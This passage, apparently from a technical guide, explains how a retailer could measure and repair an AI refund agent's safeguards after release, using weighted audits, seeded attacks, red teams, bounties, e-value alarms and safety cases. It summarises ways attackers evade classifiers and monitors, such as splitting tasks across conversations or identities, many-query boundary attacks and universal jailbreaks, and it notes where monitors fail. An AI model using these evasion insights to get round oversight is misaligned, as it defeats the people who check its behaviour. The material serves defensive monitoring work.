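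| Expected hostile conversations exceed 10,000 a year | Recalculates the tolerated rate and retests if it falls |

Urgent fixes need an exception, because a full test could delay the repair of a known weakness for weeks. If a change only makes the gate stricter, the retailer lets the builders release it after it passes the regression set, but requires the full test within 30 days. The retailer also puts the pass's expiry date into the payment code, so that every refund goes to a clerk if nobody has renewed the pass by then.

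## Measuring the failure rate after release

During a test, the retailer's testers know which customers are lying because they wrote the false claims. After release, a wrongful refund that no layer flags looks just like a legitimate one in the payment records, so the failures that matter most are hard to count.

### Misses that nobody flagged

Suppose a large service receives a million requests a day, ten of them harmful, and its gate misses 5% of the harmful ones. On average, one harmful request gets through every two days. Staff who read 1,000 randomly chosen requests a day would find a miss about once every five and a half years.

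The refund desk is smaller but has the same problem. If the agent makes ten wrongful payments a year, the most the retailer will accept, and auditors check a random 1% of refunds (about 100 a day), their sample will include one wrongful payment every ten years on average. They may not recognise it even then, because a lie about a broken vase may leave no trace in any record.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that the block rate can't reveal these misses, because they appear as approved traffic. Complaints aren't much better, because a customer who receives $300 they weren't owed has no reason to complain.

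Reading more requests is tiring and expensive, and people overlook rare things. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, an article on airport baggage checks, describes studies in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. Misses at the large service would be much rarer, at one in every two million requests staff read.

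### Sampling by risk and weighting the results

A risk score that is easy to compute can help auditors choose which requests to read. It might combine the size of a refund, the age of the account and how close the gate came to blocking the payment. If 80% of the large service's misses are among the 1,000 highest-scoring requests each day, auditors who read those 1,000 will find a miss about every two and a half days, 800 times as often as with a random sample of the same size.

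The share of misses in such a sample says nothing about the share in all traffic, because the auditors chose requests that were likely to be harmful. To correct for this, they count each miss according to how likely the audit was to include it:

Estimated misses = sum, over the misses found, of 1 / (chance that the audit included that request)

A miss counts once if the auditors read every request in its group, and 18 times if they read one request in 18, because it then stands for about 17 other misses that they didn't read. The table applies these weights to 30 days at the large service, with 2,000 audits a day and invented results.

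| Risk score | Requests | Audited | Misses found | Each counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest 1,000 each day | 30,000 | 30,000 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Next 9,000 each day | 270,000 | 15,000 | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| All others | 29,700,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 1,980 | 0 |
| Total | 30,000,000 | 60,000 | 13 | | 30 |

The weighted estimate is one miss per million requests. Without the weights, it would be 13 in 60,000, or 217 per million. The weighted estimate is still rough. At 0.5 misses a day, the true number of misses is 15, so one lucky find in the middle group has doubled the estimate.

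The last row is the least certain. By the formula for tests without failures, finding no misses in 15,000 audits is consistent with up to about 5,900 misses among the other 29.7 million requests. Using a quarter of the audits on this group is worthwhile even when they find nothing, because they are the only protection against a wrong risk score. If attackers discovered a method that scored low and used it successfully 1,000 times a day, the audit of high scores would find none of these misses, while the random audit of the rest would find about one every two days.

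Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to images and videos that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its views and its risk score. A small constant added to the score keeps every item's chance above zero. For the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. The measured rate correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that the reports had been an incomplete measure of violations.

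Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power gave an interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself, because a few finds that were unlikely to be sampled had very large weights.

Pinterest uses a language model to label its sample, and people check a random part of the labels. The large service's misses are so rare that a language model judge's false positives would far outnumber them, so the judge could only narrow down what people have to read.

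### Seeded attacks

A seeded attack is a harmless test attack placed in live traffic to see whether the defences catch it. Airports have done this for years by projecting pictures of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these fake threats. Many airports use such rates to decide which screeners need more training.

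That 88% would overstate the share of real weapons the screeners catch if the fakes are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and 34% had a visible flaw or an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They included extra images that screeners had missed, then weighted the results to correct for this, as the auditors do above. The problem was mostly confined to images of loose items in trays, 65% of which looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of images of bags.

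At the refund desk, staff could open ordinary-looking accounts, place real orders and then ask for refunds they are not owed. Any payment goes to a card the retailer controls. Because staff know the facts of each order, they can count bypasses without guessing. They can also find faults that the test environment doesn't have, because the requests pass through the live prompts, settings and payment code. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs can defeat even a perfect classifier.

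Seeded attacks measure how well the defences handle known methods, so they don't show how often real attacks happen or what new methods attackers use. They also stop being useful if the builders train the gate on them, or if they all come from accounts opened on the same afternoon. The retailer can also add known wrongful refunds to the auditors' queue to measure how many the auditors miss.

### Red teams, bounties and reports

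The retailer has several other ways to learn about failures, and they measure different things.

| Instrument | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted audit | Rate of misses that an auditor can recognise | Lies that leave no trace |
| Seeded attacks | Whether the live defences still stop known methods | New methods and the number of real attacks |
| Continuing red team | Effort needed to find a new bypass | How many attackers will make that effort |
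| Bug bounty | Methods that outsiders find and report | Methods worth more to use than to report |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed | Harm without an unhappy victim |
| Account monitoring | Persistence and repetition | Success on the first try |

After release, a red team keeps searching the system for new weaknesses, and part of this work can be automated. In an October 2026 talk listed by SecWest, Rajesh Khanna Bolloju describes programs that continuously generate attacks and send them through a live classifier. Confirmed misses and wrongly blocked requests go into the training data, and a new version replaces the old one only if it still catches enough attacks and keeps false alarms within a limit. Cunningham and colleagues write that people still need to attack the system periodically, because developers who rely only on synthetic tests can overfit to them.

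A bug bounty pays outsiders to look for bypasses, as the paid public challenge did for a week. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, considers how far software companies' methods for handling reported flaws can be adapted to AI safeguards. A patched guardrail may still fail on a reworded attack, whereas a software bug is usually gone once fixed. The number of reports also depends on the reward and on who is looking, so a month with few reports doesn't prove that the bypass rate has fallen.

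Incident reports are most useful when a failure harms someone who is likely to report it. A customer will probably complain if someone else used their account to collect a refund, or if the gate wrongly blocked them. Misses that harm no customer are less likely to be reported, so the retailer will hear far more about false alarms than about misses, which may tempt managers to loosen the gate.

### Patterns across many requests

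An attacker who needs several tries leaves more evidence than any single request. In the retailer's first test, 20% of attack conversations reached the gate and it blocked 90% of those, so 18% of conversations ended in a block. At that rate, a customer who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of being blocked at least twice. If the gate wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests independently, an honest customer who makes three requests in a month has about a 0.03% chance of being blocked at least twice. Two blocks in a month are therefore a good reason for a clerk to look at the account, though the gate may repeatedly block an honest customer because of how they write.

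*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests looking for near-copies of requests that the system has already refused. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute found that an automated attack on deployed classifiers needed hundreds of thousands of queries, many of which were flagged. They recommend monitoring traffic in batches as well as one interaction at a time.

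Attackers may also spread a harmful task over separate conversations. *Magnet* (2026) found that this worked against some models but made little difference against others. It argues for monitoring each user instead of each request. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested a monitor that looked for clusters of harmful requests across many conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but attackers could still often avoid detection.

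All of these methods depend on knowing which requests belong together. The retailer can link accounts that share a card or a delivery address, but this will also link members of the same household. Stricter identity checks would help more, but *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that they reduce users' access and privacy.

### An alarm that can be checked every day

The retailer wants to know quickly if the bypass rate rises, so it will look at the results every morning. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for this because their 5% chance of a false alarm applies to one look at a sample of a size fixed in advance. If the retailer repeats a standard test at equal intervals as results accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten looks and 37% after a hundred. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou,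 Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who keeps looking forever is certain to get a false alarm.

They use e-values instead, which work like the winnings from a fair bet. The retailer starts with a score of 1 and bets that the bypass rate has risen from 0.1% to 1%. After each seeded attack, it multiplies the score by:

Chance of this result at a 1% bypass rate / chance of this result at a 0.1% bypass rate

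A bypass multiplies the score by 0.01/0.001, or 10. An attack that the system stops multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average multiplier is 1 (0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 = 1), so the score isn't expected to grow. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the score *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the retailer checks it.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. Each day, the retailer calculates such a score against every possible bypass rate, and the rates whose scores have never reached 20 form that day's interval. There is at least a 95% chance that all the intervals, from the first day to the last, contain the true rate. They are wider than ordinary intervals because this guarantee covers every day together.

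The simple score has a practical flaw. After 100 days with 50 seeded attacks each and no bypass, it is so close to zero that more than 20 bypasses would be needed to raise the alarm. The usual remedy is to restart. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which monitors credit-risk models, uses restarts of this kind. The retailer's rule could be:

1. Send 50 different seeded attacks a day, in the expected proportions.
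2. Begin each day with yesterday's score, or with 1 if yesterday's score was lower.
3. Multiply by 10 for each bypass and by 0.991 for each attack that the system stops.
4. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 365 at the end of a day.

With restarts, the guarantee is that false alarms will be at least 365 days apart on average, as long as the bypass rate stays at or below 0.1%. The table shows an invented week in which the agent gets worse.

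| Day | Bypasses in 50 attacks | Score at the end of the day |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 26 |
| 5 | 1 | 168 |
| 6 | 1 | 1,079 (alarm) |

Three bypasses in one day would set off the alarm immediately. If the rate suddenly rose to 1%, the alarm would take about nine days on average to go off. With about 27 real hostile conversations a day, the retailer would make two or three wrongful payments in that time, which it can afford. If only one attack family got through, the overall rate might barely change, so the retailer could also keep a score for each family. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if they depend on each other, so the retailer could average the scores without a further correction.

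The guarantee holds only if the calculation accounts for any dependence between results. Han and Qu (2026) tested an always-valid alarm in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, using real data such as weather and electricity use, where each measurement resembles the one before. At a nominal 5% level, at most about 7 of 135 runs on unaltered data should have raised an alarm, but all 135 did. On artificial data without this dependence, the same program raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

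The response to the alarms also did damage. Each alarm made the forecasting program adapt faster, which made its error 12 times as large during one disturbance. Han and Qu recommend testing an alarm on clean data before relying on it. For the retailer, that means running the rule on months of normal operation and not sending the same script 50 times a day. The retailer should also choose a response that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as sending refunds above $100 to clerks until someone has checked the results.

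Sandoval and Topcu describe an alarm that doesn't need seeded attacks. A small model reads the classifier's internal state and estimates how likely each verdict is to be wrong, and the alarm goes off when likely errors become more common. In 100 simulated runs with ten kinds of new harmful content, it detected the change every time. But at the median first alarm, the attack already made up 11.5% of traffic. Hostile conversations make up only about 0.3% of the refund agent's traffic, so this alarm might never detect them.

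### Repairing a gate quickly

Once the retailer finds a new attack, it wants to stop similar ones before many people use them. Peng, Michael and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one successful example of each of six attack strategies, had a language model write about 1,000 variations of each, and trained a guard on these variations along with harmless requests. Attack success fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for altered versions of them, with little increase in refusals of harmless requests.

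Those results are for older models and published attacks. Peng and colleagues also assumed that someone could recognise a successful attack afterwards, which is the hardest part at the refund desk. A year later, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reported that a guard learned some simple attacks after only two rounds of updates and kept most of its earlier accuracy.

Companies now use rapid repair in live products. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system at the Chinese security company Sangfor that writes training examples for a new threat, checks them, retrains the guard and tests the result. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training data,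 and people took over.

The harmless examples were important to this result. On one new kind of attack, the original guard already caught 97% of harmful requests, but it also blocked 67% of harmless ones written in the same style. After the update, it caught 98% of the harmful requests and blocked fewer than 2% of the harmless ones. Training it only on more attacks could have made it block even more harmless requests.

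Ming and colleagues still have a person confirm each threat before an update begins, to make it harder for an attacker to feed false examples into the training data. The 16 to 24 hours therefore don't include the time before anyone notices the attack. If the retailer takes nine days to notice a problem, cutting the repair from four days to one shortens the total only from 13 days to 10.

Sangfor's standard for release is also much looser than the retailer's. A new version must score at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, and its score on any earlier threat may fall by up to 5 points. This standard is sensible for closing a large gap quickly, but meeting it doesn't show that a system meets a limit of 0.1%, so the system still needs the retest after a repair.

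### A safety case that continues after release

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In a 2025 example, Clymer and colleagues connect red-team results to a decision about a hypothetical AI assistant, and then to what the developer must do after release.

The red team first measures delay, the hours testers spend evading the safeguards to get harmful requests answered. Banning accounts during the main test would slow the testers down and make the results erratic, so the developer instead adds a time penalty for each ban. A separate team estimates the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account.

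The developer then works out how this delay affects an attacker's chance of success. Experts estimate the chance that a novice would cause serious harm after a given time with an *unguarded* assistant. With safeguards, the novice reaches the same chance only after spending the extra hours as well:

Chance with safeguards after (working time + evasion time) = chance without safeguards after working time

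Suppose a novice with an unguarded assistant has a 20% chance of success after 100 hours, and getting the same answers from a guarded one takes another 150 hours. With the guarded assistant, the novice reaches a 20% chance only after 250 hours, and many novices will have given up by then. The developer estimates how much harm the assistant adds by putting these chances into the full version of the retailer's calculation of yearly harm.

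After release, the red team keeps attacking and the developer keeps updating the estimate. Testers may search the internet for new methods and buy them on black markets, as real attackers could. If the estimate is on course to exceed the limit, the developer promises to improve the safeguards within one month or, in an extreme case, to restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues check the one-month period with a simulation in which the safeguards suddenly stop working because someone releases a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because a novice needs a long time to use the answers. A correction within one month would therefore come in time.

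That margin depends on how soon the developer notices. The one month begins when the developer identifies the rising risk, but the three months begin when attackers get the method. If attackers keep it secret for ten weeks, a developer that then takes a month will be too late.

The simulation also keeps the number and timing of attempts the same after the jailbreak's release, although a working method would probably attract more people. Even testers far more skilled than the novices may miss a method that an expert later publishes, and novices can then use that method without any skill.

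In the example, only the developer's own policy supports the claim that it will act within a month. That promise needs stronger evidence, because a company might hesitate to restrict a profitable product in response to a rising estimate that it knows is uncertain. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release, and a record of such drills would be better evidence than a written promise. An outside body with the power to enforce the deadline would be better still.

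Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to apply when a few requests can cause serious harm or when the harm comes quickly. The refund desk has both problems, though with much smaller losses. If someone published a lie that worked half the time and every hostile customer used it, the agent would make about 14 wrongful payments in each day's 27 hostile conversations, exceeding its yearly allowance of ten on the first day. In a month it would make more than 400, costing over $120,000 at $300 each.

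The retailer can't retrain a gate that fast, so its safety case has to rely on a simpler response. It could commit to sending all refunds to clerks within an hour of confirming such a method, and practise the switch twice a year. It also needs a daily limit on total automatic refunds, because staff may not notice the method on the first day.

### Limits of monitoring

Most monitoring happens after the fact. An audit may find a wrongful refund and help prevent the next one, but by then the money has gone. That delay is acceptable for a small refund, but not for instructions for making a weapon. Monitors that run during a conversation could act sooner, but they are often bad at identifying when to act. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. The better ones could usually tell harmful conversations from harmless ones. But when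 an attacker had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, every monitor was bad at raising the alarm after the agent's first harmful step and before the attack was complete.

Monitors also miss some attacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a model's internal activity for signs of hacking. Attackers succeeded at least once on 77 of 88 harmful behaviours without the monitor, and they still had at least one unflagged success on 16 with it. The monitor flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, so it is a useful addition, but an attacker who needs just one of those 16 behaviours could still succeed.

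Auditors have to read private conversations. At the refund desk, these may include home addresses, photographs of someone's living room or an explanation of why a customer couldn't collect a parcel. Random audits are the hardest to justify to customers because almost everyone in the sample has done nothing wrong. Pinterest's system samples content without using people's identities, limits access to the results and deletes them after a time. The retailer could remove names and addresses before an audit, but it can't detect repeated attempts without knowing who made each request.

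Finally, a drop in flagged attacks is ambiguous. If they fall from 30 a week to none, the attackers may have given up or found a method that nobody flags, or the logging program may have crashed. Seeded attacks can at least detect a crash. If the gate blocks 18% of attack conversations, as in the first test, 50 independent seeded attacks a day should produce about nine blocks. The chance of none is about 1 in 20,000, so if the log shows no blocks for a day, the retailer should stop automatic refunds until someone finds out why.
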